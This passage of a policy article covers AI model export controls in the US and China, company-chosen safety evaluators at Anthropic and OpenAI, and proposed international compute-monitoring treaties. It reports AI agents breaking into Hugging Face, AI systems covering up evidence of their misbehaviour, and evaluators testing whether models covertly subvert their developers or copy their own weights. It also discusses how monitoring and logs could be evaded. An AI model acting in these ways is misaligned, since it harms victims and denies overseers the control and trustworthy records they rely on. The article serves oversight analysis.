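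US export law has long treated the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. This rule is very hard to apply to a product with many users. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, told ChinaTalk that Anthropic would have had to verify its users' identities even inside the United States. Anthropic announced that it could not block only foreign persons at short notice, and it switched the models off for all users worldwide.

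French President Macron raised the matter at the G7 summit that month, at a lunch with Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. He warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, this would damage American AI companies as well as the economies that build on their products.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the use of Mythos 5 by a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not settle the status of Fable 5. Access to Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown, with additional safeguards. According to the National Law Review, Mythos was still available only to approved US institutions in July, and nothing about the episode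 had appeared in the Federal Register.

The shutdown could happen quickly because Anthropic controlled the service. A government can reach every user of a closed model within hours through one company. If foreign customers had held their own copies of the weights, a letter to Anthropic would not have stopped them from running the model.

### Is giving access an export?

Commerce relied on two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets it set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

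Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the second ground has some factual basis, given the models' reported offensive capabilities. But they find no precedent for using a provision about particular countries to require a licence for every foreign person. They also doubt that a model counts as "technology" under the statute, which defines the term as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. The letter did not say what that other item was. ECCN 4E091 had covered model weights, but Commerce had never before treated a model itself as the controlled technology.

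The sharpest dispute is over remote access, since Anthropic's customers never receive the weights. Under BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, export controls do not cover remote use of cloud software if the provider transfers no technology or source code. All three opinions were still on the agency's website, according to Mondaq. Even the security guidelines in the AI Diffusion Rule did not prohibit access to models through a programming interface. The Remote Access Security Act, then pending in Congress, also suggests that BIS did not already have power over remote access.

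Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, has sued to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that it exceeds the government's statutory authority.

There is a reasonable policy case for regulating access to models, though it doesn't show that access counts as an export under existing law. A foreign intelligence service that obtains working attack code from a model has gained something dangerous, wherever the model runs. A rival can also use a model's answers to help build its own. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported that in July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese company Moonshot of doing this to US models through distillation, which means training a new model on an existing one's outputs.

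How much a monitor would have to watch depends on whether foreign access to a closed model counts as an export. If it does, every foreign user receives a transfer, and the monitor would need customer records covering millions of people. If only the movement of weights counts, the monitor could concentrate on a small number of files and the buildings that hold them.

### China's Announcement 48

China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement 48 on 16 October 2026. It proposes 40 additions to China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, 23 of them in AI. It also requires exporters to register exports of those technologies until the revised catalogue takes effect. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal stresses in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) that the duty to register is already law, while the prohibitions and licences are still proposals.

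Of the 23 AI technologies, the ministries propose to prohibit the export of six and to require a licence for 17. The entry for large models covers weights, important intermediate versions saved during training, source code, architecture, and methods for faster training and use. A model falls within it by meeting any one of three tests, which ChinaTalk (2026) sets out:

| Test | What it catches |
|---|---|
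| At least 10²⁶ training operations | No Chinese model released by 20 October; the largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Four Chinese models since mid-2024, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 |
| "Global leading" capability | Models in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, safety or volume of use |

The first threshold, for training operations, is the same as the one in ECCN 4E091, but no Chinese model meets it for now because China has fewer advanced chips. The second, for parameters, suits Chinese models better. Chinese developers often use "mixture of experts" designs, which have very many parameters but use only a small share of them for each task, so counting training operations understates how capable these models are. A developer could still avoid the parameter threshold by stopping just below 2 trillion. It is harder to predict which models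 would meet the third threshold, because the draft doesn't specify a ranking body and existing rankings often disagree.

Other entries in the draft, based on training data, would prohibit the export of models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data" and then provided as a service, and would restrict those trained on "important data". Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that a model can be covered even if its training data stays in China. A company that gives a foreign customer only the weights may therefore need a licence. There is an exception if important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the total and the company meets conditions on security and on what the model can reproduce.

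In the Chinese commerce ministry's answers to reporters, published in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), what counts as an export depends on whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. Suppose a Chinese company has an unpublished model with 2.4 trillion parameters. If customers in Singapore use it over the internet, the company exports nothing under the draft. If it installs the weights on a customer's servers in Singapore, it needs a licence. It also needs a licence to install them on its own cloud servers there, but could get one automatically because the ministry considers the risk easier to control. In the June letter, the US government took nearly the opposite approach by restricting access whether or not any weights moved.

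**Registration.** An exporter must now register with the commerce ministry before it does any of the following:

- transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad;
- licenses technology held in China for use abroad, which includes licensing model weights;
- lets a foreign entity become the technology's owner or actual controller;
- makes any other export that the ministry specifies.

The duty also covers exports that have begun but are not complete. ChinaTalk connects the third trigger to Manus, a start-up that had moved from China to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after reviews by the commerce ministry and the state planning agency. Under the new system, a similar sale would raise export issues as well as investment issues.

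The registration form covers the recipient, the technology code, the user, the intended use and the secrecy grade. It also covers exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open release and to sharing code within a group of companies. This is a notification system, in which the exporter decides whether its technology is covered and supplies all the information on the form. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) warned on 20 November that the range of activities that exporters must register was still unsettled, so even a careful company could misjudge what it must register.

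Registering is different from getting permission. Under the final catalogue, officials would decide on licences for restricted technologies, and ChinaTalk describes how provincial and central authorities share power over those decisions. The commerce ministry has also promised to treat some exports to fellow members of the World AI Cooperation Organization more leniently. The United States similarly eases chip licences for favoured partners.

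The consultation closed on 15 November. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the amendments as proposed, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final text.

### Open release

The US and China both make a large exception for open weights, for much the same reason. Once a developer has published a file, requiring a licence to send another copy does not restrict access to it. The US control, ECCN 4E091, exempted published weights. China's draft excludes technology already in the public domain and offers automatic licences for new open releases, which the ministry says would let companies export more or less as soon as they report. ChinaTalk says the draft gives developers an incentive to publish large models before the rules become final.

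Supporters of open models oppose further controls. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and other industry leaders argue that open weights help AI develop over the long term and make it more secure. Chinese companies also have a commercial reason to object, because publishing their models has won them users and trust abroad, at some cost in revenue, and slow licensing would take that advantage away. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) predicts that the size threshold will become a growing burden, since Alibaba plans models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

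In August 2026 the White House told US companies that Chinese open-weight models would not be subject to testing under its new safety framework. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be out of date almost at once.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes the opposite view and wants mandatory government safety reviews of both open and closed models. His company has a commercial interest in the outcome because it sells closed models that compete with free ones, just as Nvidia has an interest because it sells chips to people who run open models. The argument for his position doesn't depend on that interest. Open release makes a model available to everyone, including the military and intelligence users that export controls are meant to exclude, and nobody can reverse it. Requiring a license to send one copy to a hospital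 in Malaysia while ignoring open release therefore leaves the larger risk uncontrolled.

The objection is sound for weights that are already public but much weaker for unreleased models, because any monitor, national or international, can affect who gets the weights only before they are published. China's automatic licence would at least give the government advance notice of a release. If approval really is automatic, though, officials would have no ready way to act on that notice.

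### What a government learns about a copy sent abroad

A Chinese company must now tell its government before it licenses covered weights to a foreign customer, while an American company generally has no such duty.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | What the government learns |
|---|---|---|
| ECCN 4E091 | Deleted, never enforced | Details in licence applications; security certificates for storage under the exception |
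| US rules since 19 November | In force | No routine notice of copies, unless BIS has imposed a licence requirement on the developer |
| China's interim registration | In force since 16 October | Recipient, user and intended use, if the exporter registers |
| China's draft catalogue | Proposed | A licence application, or a quick filing where approval is automatic |

Neither government has promised to pass this information to the country that receives the weights, and neither has a routine way to confirm that a developer made only the copies it declared. A Chinese company could register one copy for Singapore and send another elsewhere, and the form would not show it.

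The United States still has several powers over weights. The two legal grounds for the June letter did not depend on ECCN 4E091, so Commerce can try them again unless a court rejects them. Mondaq also mentions 0Y521, a holding category on the control list in which BIS could publish the technical features that make a model a concern. Developers would then know in advance which models were covered, unlike in June.

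Other government powers over weights depend on controlling access to chips. Under the January 2026 policy on H200-class sales to China, cloud companies that receive the chips must promise not to transfer model weights trained on them, the National Law Review reports. That promise is as hard to check inside China as the other conditions on use. BIS also warned in May 2025 that it could put a foreign company on the Entity List for training models for Chinese parties if the models could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The threat would matter less to a company that already has the weights and enough hardware to run them.

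## Monitors chosen by the companies

An assessor working inside a company is more likely than an export-control agency to learn about copies the company makes of its own model weights, because the company may hold the only record of them. Since September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have both arranged to let in outside assessors they chose themselves to judge how dangerous the models are and whether the safeguards work. Neither company has announced a mandate for the assessors to track weights or chips.

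### The case for private contracts

Companies can sign contracts with monitors quickly. Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised embedded evaluators on 12 September, and 33 days later the company announced that six people from METR had desks in its offices. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. OpenAI took 65 days to reach agreements with four assessors. Laws and treaties can take longer. Congress was already considering the Remote Access Security Act in June and still hasn't passed it, and an inspection treaty would need the consent of several governments.

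Anthropic also argues that evaluators can't see enough from outside a company. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, it compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners, whom regulators station inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any observer. Anthropic admits that the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that banks don't choose their examiners.

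Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly pursue goals of their own, argues that tests on a finished model won't be enough to detect such behaviour. It wants third parties to examine the versions saved during training, the training data and how the developer responded to warning signs, none of which an evaluator can see through an ordinary customer account.

Some evidence suggests that inside access works. In March 2026 a METR employee finished three weeks of attacks on Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own). Staff from METR and from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, later spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. METR reports that both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities.

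The companies' other concern is secrecy. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, describe a standoff in which developers restrict access because they fear leaks, leaving evaluators without the information they need. Their report, which Google supported, lists seven security risks of outside access, including model theft, accidental exposure and access that continues after the work ends. A contract can reduce these risks by giving evaluators only the access a task requires, for a fixed period. Anthropic's contract also isolates the six METR evaluators from their colleagues, so that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the team is doing.

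Thieves can target evaluators too. METR (2026) says it runs security tests and audits at least once a year and escalates alerts that stay unresolved for 12 hours. Attackers still stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its public-facing systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Some conflicts of interest would remain even if the companies didn't choose their evaluators, because few people are qualified for the work. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom says the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard, adds that people with enough expertise will probably have had contact with the companies. A government or an international body would have to recruit from the same small group.

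### The September pledges and the White House Accord

The pledges followed an attack in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the software company Hugging Face. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood examine its internal records, and their report revealed the scale of the attack. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the researchers had only two days on site at first and six in the end. The researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers.

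On the day of Amodei's pledge, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would follow. He promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, a phrase critics have since cited in criticizing OpenAI.

On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company promised to monitor its models and to have an internal team check the monitoring. It also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether these controls work as intended, and to have an independent board committee receive the results. The clauses, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*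 (2026), contain no terms on who pays the auditor, what it may publish or when the company may dismiss it.

The Accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single method of testing (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so a company can choose both the auditor and the test. Desai (2026) asks in *Schellman CEO* who will audit the AI auditors, though her own firm sells assessments of this kind.

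### Anthropic's terms

METR's six evaluators have company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague. The evaluators cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but Clubic reports that Anthropic generally intends to share details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

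Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can object to a redaction publicly without revealing the redacted text. These terms followed a hard negotiation. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish.

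METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. METR has disclosed that this gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. Its money comes from individuals, philanthropies and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. In August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in commitments raised over six months. If METR fell out with Anthropic, it would therefore lose its access to the company's models but keep its income.

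Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review. It also plans an intermediate level, at which evaluators would receive more information and could publish without approval, subject to redactions they could dispute.

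Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is to test models and assess whether they behave as intended. NPR initially reported that Accenture's evaluators would have access similar to that of employees, but in October Anthropic said that all its partnerships except the one with METR were at an early stage and more limited. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools to business customers. Tom's Hardware reports that the two companies have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards.

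### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

OpenAI says it had let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. Its November agreements go further by giving four organisations access to some of the material its own researchers use. OpenAI was under pressure when it announced them. California had just sued the company over the Hugging Face attack and about 80 such incidents, by the state attorney general's count, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

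A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Apollo will publish two reports. According to Apollo's statement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

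OpenAI decides which employees Apollo may interview. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI can also withhold information for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, a stage of training in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. The two have provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring systems.

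Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, using models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He mentions a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

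Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more staff. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily, but concludes that they don't fulfill Altman's promise.

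| Assessor | Access | Payment | Publication | Termination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of internal risk teams | None from Anthropic | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute | Not reported |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of one risk-report chapter | Not reported | Needs approval | Not reported |
| Accenture at Anthropic | More limited than METR's | Fee not reported | More limited than METR's | Not reported |
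| METR at OpenAI | One training run, with its monitoring records | METR takes none for risk assessments | After redaction | Not reported |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, data and staff | Not reported | Two reports, after redaction | Runs for four months; early exit not reported |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Pre-approved models, documents and staff | Not reported | After redaction | Not reported |
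| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internals of models in training | Not reported | Mainly internal, some findings public | Not reported |

The missing termination terms are a serious gap. If a company can end an arrangement whenever it likes, it may do so after the first damaging report, and the evaluator would then lose the right to publish.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, published an open letter on 18 September that more than 100 people have signed, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five requirements: independence, a range of viewpoints, transparency, protection from retaliation, and access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees.

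To count as independent, an evaluator must keep full editorial control, and its pay can't depend on what it finds. AI companies must not own or govern it, or have other significant business with it. METR appears to meet these conditions at Anthropic. Accenture doesn't, because it has other business with the company, and SecureBio lacks editorial control as long as it needs approval to publish. Apollo Research, an evaluator at OpenAI, helps protect its independence by removing anyone with a financial interest in a company from that company's evaluation.

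Both companies have done reasonably well at bringing in several organisations. However, OpenAI's four all work on alignment and safeguards in this first phase, while Anthropic has also engaged a biosecurity specialist.

The signatories accept redactions only through a time-limited process that protects critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. Anthropic's terms with METR come close to this, though press accounts don't mention a time limit. The rule that OpenAI must confirm what employees tell Apollo is harder to reconcile with the letter, since it lets the company block publication of an employee's account unless Apollo can prove it by other means. The signatories also want evaluators to have unfiltered contact with the board. The board committees promised in the Accord could provide this if they receive the reports unedited.

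METR's earlier work shows why the power to withhold evidence matters. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what was withheld from the public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assessed a report that relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR saw some of that evidence through other collaborations but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

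Protection from retaliation includes funding that continues after an unwelcome finding and safeguards against lawsuits. METR gets such funding from donations. Press accounts of the two companies' terms mention no protection against lawsuits for any of the evaluators.

The letter allows exceptions to employee-level access only for sensitive data about customers and other third parties. Anthropic's refusal to show METR its model architecture falls short of that standard, and OpenAI's lists of approved staff fall much further short. Even so, the new arrangements improve on common practice. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that outside evaluators often get limited access and information and little time. Before OpenAI released its Astra model, for example, SecureBio agreed to a five-day evaluation and received four business days. According to the Forum's AEF-1 standard for evaluations,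 at least 20 business days are often necessary.

Jacob Steinhardt, who runs Transluce, signed the letter in a personal capacity. Two months later, Transluce accepted an agreement that limited it to pre-approved staff and documents. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who also signed the letter, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal mandates would change this.

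### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni was also involved in the investigation.

Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, without giving details, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says he learned in his exit call that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her over her access to an executive's email. She says she had once needed that access for work and had been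 unable to get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI rejects this account. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), it told NPR that the three had broken its policies on sensitive information more than once and that the violations went beyond their contacts with an outside evaluator. An internal memo that OpenAI shared with NPR included the sentence "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company also spoke of a "significant breach of trust", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

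OpenAI has not published enough detail for outsiders to judge the alleged violations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz accepts that the company could have had good reasons that it can't easily disclose, though he notes that most outside commentators believed the researchers. METR declined to comment.

The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR in November, though on narrower terms than METR wanted. The three also feared that colleagues would become afraid to talk to outsiders, which is harder to check. The Forum's conditions protect evaluators from retaliation but not the employees who speak to them. Even an evaluator with full access to a company's files may need an employee to point out which ones matter. The three asked OpenAI to set clear rules on how its staff may work with external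 safety organisations.

### Transfers and the published mandates

None of the mandates that Anthropic, OpenAI or their assessors have announced explicitly covers where a company copies its weights, who rents computing power or what hardware the company buys. The full contracts may cover more, but no public evidence suggests that they cover transfers.

Some of this work is close to monitoring transfers of weights. METR will test how checkpoints (saved versions of the weights) from OpenAI's training run behave, but it will not track where copies exist. Apollo will check whether models have attempted subversion during internal use, which could reveal that a model tried to copy its own weights to an outside server, but not that an executive ordered a copy. At Anthropic, METR may publish findings on the company's "practices", which could in principle include how it stores and moves weights, but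 neither organisation has announced that they do.

Employee-level access might not fill the gap. Under the Forum's letter, evaluators get access to the same systems as senior staff who carry out comparable risk assessments. Employees who test models for dangerous behaviour usually don't need to see purchase orders or data-centre leases, so evaluators with the same permissions might not see them either.

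The Accord adds little here. Nvidia signed it, but its auditor would examine controls on how models behave, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, not on where chips go. The evaluator agreements announced so far are with AI developers, and none covers a chip reseller or a company that mainly rents out data centres.

### Clauses that would cover transfers

The contract would first have to include transfers in the scope of the evaluation, because access "for the purposes of their evaluations", in the words of the Forum's letter, depends on that scope. The developer would also have to list every site that holds a complete copy of a covered model and report each new copy before or soon after making it.

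To check the list, the evaluator would need storage and network logs showing who read the weight files, when, and where the data went. If a developer declares three copies of a one-terabyte model, but the logs show a fourth complete read and a terabyte going to an undeclared address in Malaysia, the evaluator can ask what happened. The logs would be weak evidence if the developer could edit them. METR argues for treating the tools that record AI behaviour as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems have begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. The same precaution makes sense for storage logs, and a separate set of logs from the cloud provider would be better still.

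To track hardware, the evaluator would need orders, invoices, delivery papers, serial numbers, leases, and records of resale or disposal. These records would have to cover subsidiaries, or a developer could buy through one that the contract didn't mention. If the developer ordered 1,000 accelerators and its inventory lists 900, the evaluator could ask about the missing 100. An evaluator with these records would know more about individual chips than BIS learns from the monthly reports that some suppliers file, because those reports don't have to include serial numbers.

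For each cloud contract, whether the developer is renting computing power or renting it out, the evaluator would need the customer's identity and ultimate parent, the location, the chips' total TPP and the duration. Existing standards could block this information, because Anthropic's terms exclude customer data and the Forum allows an exception for third parties' sensitive data. Customers and cloud providers would have to consent to the disclosure in their contracts with the developer. As a compromise, the evaluator could read the names but publish only whether the declared list was complete.

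Publishing the findings would still be contentious. Clubic reports that Anthropic treats details about its computing power as trade secrets, so the company would probably ask for redactions. But the contract could let the evaluator report any undeclared transfer without giving the exact location or the number of chips. The contract would also have to specify which governments receive the finding, since neither the exporting nor the receiving state is a party to it.

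Monitoring would also have to be continuous. An assessor that leaves after four months, as Apollo is due to do, can't detect copies of the weights made after that. A minimum notice period and a guaranteed final report would make it harder for a company to end the contract just before a sensitive transfer.

Finally, an evaluator's contract with the sender doesn't give it the right to enter the recipient's building. The developer would have to require every customer that receives weights to allow access, and a customer could refuse or buy from a competitor that doesn't require it. Any AI company could accept all these clauses within weeks, but a data-centre operator that was secretly diverting chips would have a strong reason to refuse.

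## The case for a neutral international monitor, and the case against it

A data-centre operator can refuse a private contract with a monitor, but it has to obey its own government. If Malaysia signed a treaty that admitted inspectors, an operator there would have to let them in even if it was diverting chips. Researchers have been drafting such treaties, and designing technical systems to support them, since at least 2023. No such treaty is in force, and the US government opposes anything it regards as global governance of AI.

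### Distrust between governments

If US agents reported that a Chinese company had 5,000 undeclared H200 chips, Beijing could dismiss the report as an excuse for tighter export controls. Washington would trust a Chinese inspector's count of American chips just as little. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect each country to assume that the other is hiding chips, even if both volunteer some chips for monitoring. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, AI that is substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks.

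Even an offer to talk can arouse suspicion. Asia Times (2026) reported that, before the US-China summit of September 2026, Chinese state media and commentators claimed Washington wanted to discuss AI because it feared China was gaining an advantage. They also predicted that Washington would tighten its controls on Chinese AI.

A neutral monitor that sent its findings to both sides of a transfer would also give an honest buyer of chips some protection. BIS might inspect a data centre in Malaysia in March, find every chip in place and keep the result to itself. If an American senator then accused the operator of smuggling in June, the operator would have no independent report to show its customers or its own government.

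Distrust matters most if governments want to limit AI development itself. If the United States and China agreed to cap the size of training runs, each would have a reason to cheat, and a small lead can disappear quickly. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A government would be reckless to keep to the cap without a way to check that its rival was too. Governments that want no cap need a neutral monitor less, though they could still use an accurate count of chips to settle disputes over smuggling.

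### What the main proposals ask for

An early draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), proposed a worldwide cap on the computing power used to develop AI and borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Later proposals focus more on how to check compliance.

Scher and Thiergart divide verification into three tasks: locating chips, confirming that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and confirming that a model submitted for testing is the one its developer actually uses. They assume the likely cheaters are well-resourced states, and they do not address enforcement. Most of the methods they review need years of further research, but they argue that inspectors with physical access to data centres can often substitute for the missing technology.

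In its brief, the UN Scientific Advisory Board would give much of the work to companies that rent out computing power. When a developer gave notice of a large training run, the company renting out the chips would confirm the notice before granting access to them. The Board compares this with the identity checks that banks already have to make on their customers. A developer could get round the system by renting chips in a country that had not joined. The brief carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily reflect the UN's position, so it is not evidence that the UN wants to run such a system.

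The working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* tries to avoid relying on a trusted third party. It assumes two hostile states with the best hackers in the world, and has each rely only on domestically made chips. Devices in a data centre record the traffic between its servers. The operator keeps the records and gives the other state only hashes, which are short codes that reveal nothing about the data but would no longer match if someone altered it. The other state can later demand that a random sample of the records be examined in a sealed environment. People still have to guard and inspect the site, so the design reduces the need for trusted inspectors but does not remove it.

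Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes instead that countries together build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work). They would do this through an organisation modelled on Intelsat, which ran the first global network of communications satellites. The project would have a monopoly, either in law or in practice, but someone would still have to check that no country was building a rival system.

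Several of these proposals share a contributor, Aaron Scher. He co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty and, with Thiergart, the verification report. He also took part in the expert discussion behind the UN brief and commented on the first version of *A system overview*. The agreement among these proposals is therefore weak evidence that specialists in general think such monitoring would work. The UN Board found no consensus on monitoring built into the chips, with experts' estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

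### MIRI's draft treaty

The MIRI draft is the most detailed of these texts and the only one that both names an inspecting body and gives it power over chip transfers. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work under an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The Council would appoint the body's director-general for a four-year term, renewable once, and could end the term early. Its members would fund the budget on a scale they set themselves.

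Anyone planning a training run of more than 10²² operations would have to report it, along with all the code and training data, and wait for written approval from a US inspector and a Chinese inspector at the site. Runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, with exceptions for uses such as medical technology. This limit is a hundredth of the 10²⁶ threshold in the abandoned US control on weights, and developers have already exceeded it. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

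Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. At their theoretical peak, 16 H100s would perform 10²² operations in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. Their combined total processing performance (TPP) is about 253,000, or about 2% of the 12 million at which the US remote-access rule begins to apply.

According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the technical body would track every sale or transfer of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and each one would need the body's approval. For example, a distributor in Singapore would need permission to send 1,000 H200s to Malaysia. Members would keep export controls against countries that did not join.

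Weights get less attention. The technical body could ask for saved versions of a model from a monitored training run, and it would coordinate security standards for monitored facilities. But none of the fifteen articles, as MIRI summarises them, requires a developer to declare each copy of a finished model. A company could apparently copy existing weights from a monitored data centre in Texas to another in Malaysia without telling anyone. *A system overview* comes closer to covering this, with a sample rule that would have developers register a hash of every saved version with at least one independent body. A monitor could then recognise a registered model on a monitored server, though the hash would not show how many other copies existed.

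The three most specific designs compare as follows.

| | Scher and colleagues | UN Scientific Advisory Board | *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | The United States and China at first, then as many states as possible | Not specified | Rival states, with the United States and China as the example |
| Who checks | A technical body, and US and Chinese inspectors | Providers of computing power | Each state, with its own equipment |
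| Funding | Members of the Executive Council | Not specified | Cost should stay below 10% of the monitored hardware, ideally 1% |
| Threshold | 16 H100s; 10²² training operations | "Large" training runs | Every task on monitored hardware |
| Main power | Approve chip transfers; refuse or pause training | Refuse access to chips | Demand random samples of records |

MIRI's technical body does well on the four tests of neutrality when the transfer is between the United States and China, since neither country could appoint, pay or dismiss its head alone, and both would receive information about declared training runs. It does less well when American chips go to Malaysia, which would have no vote on the Council and would see sensitive information only if the Council chose to share it.

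Setting up the body would also take time. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty could assign inspections to an agency that had existed for more than a decade, but an AI treaty would have to create one, as the commentary on an earlier MIRI draft points out (*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, "Article III").

### Sovereignty

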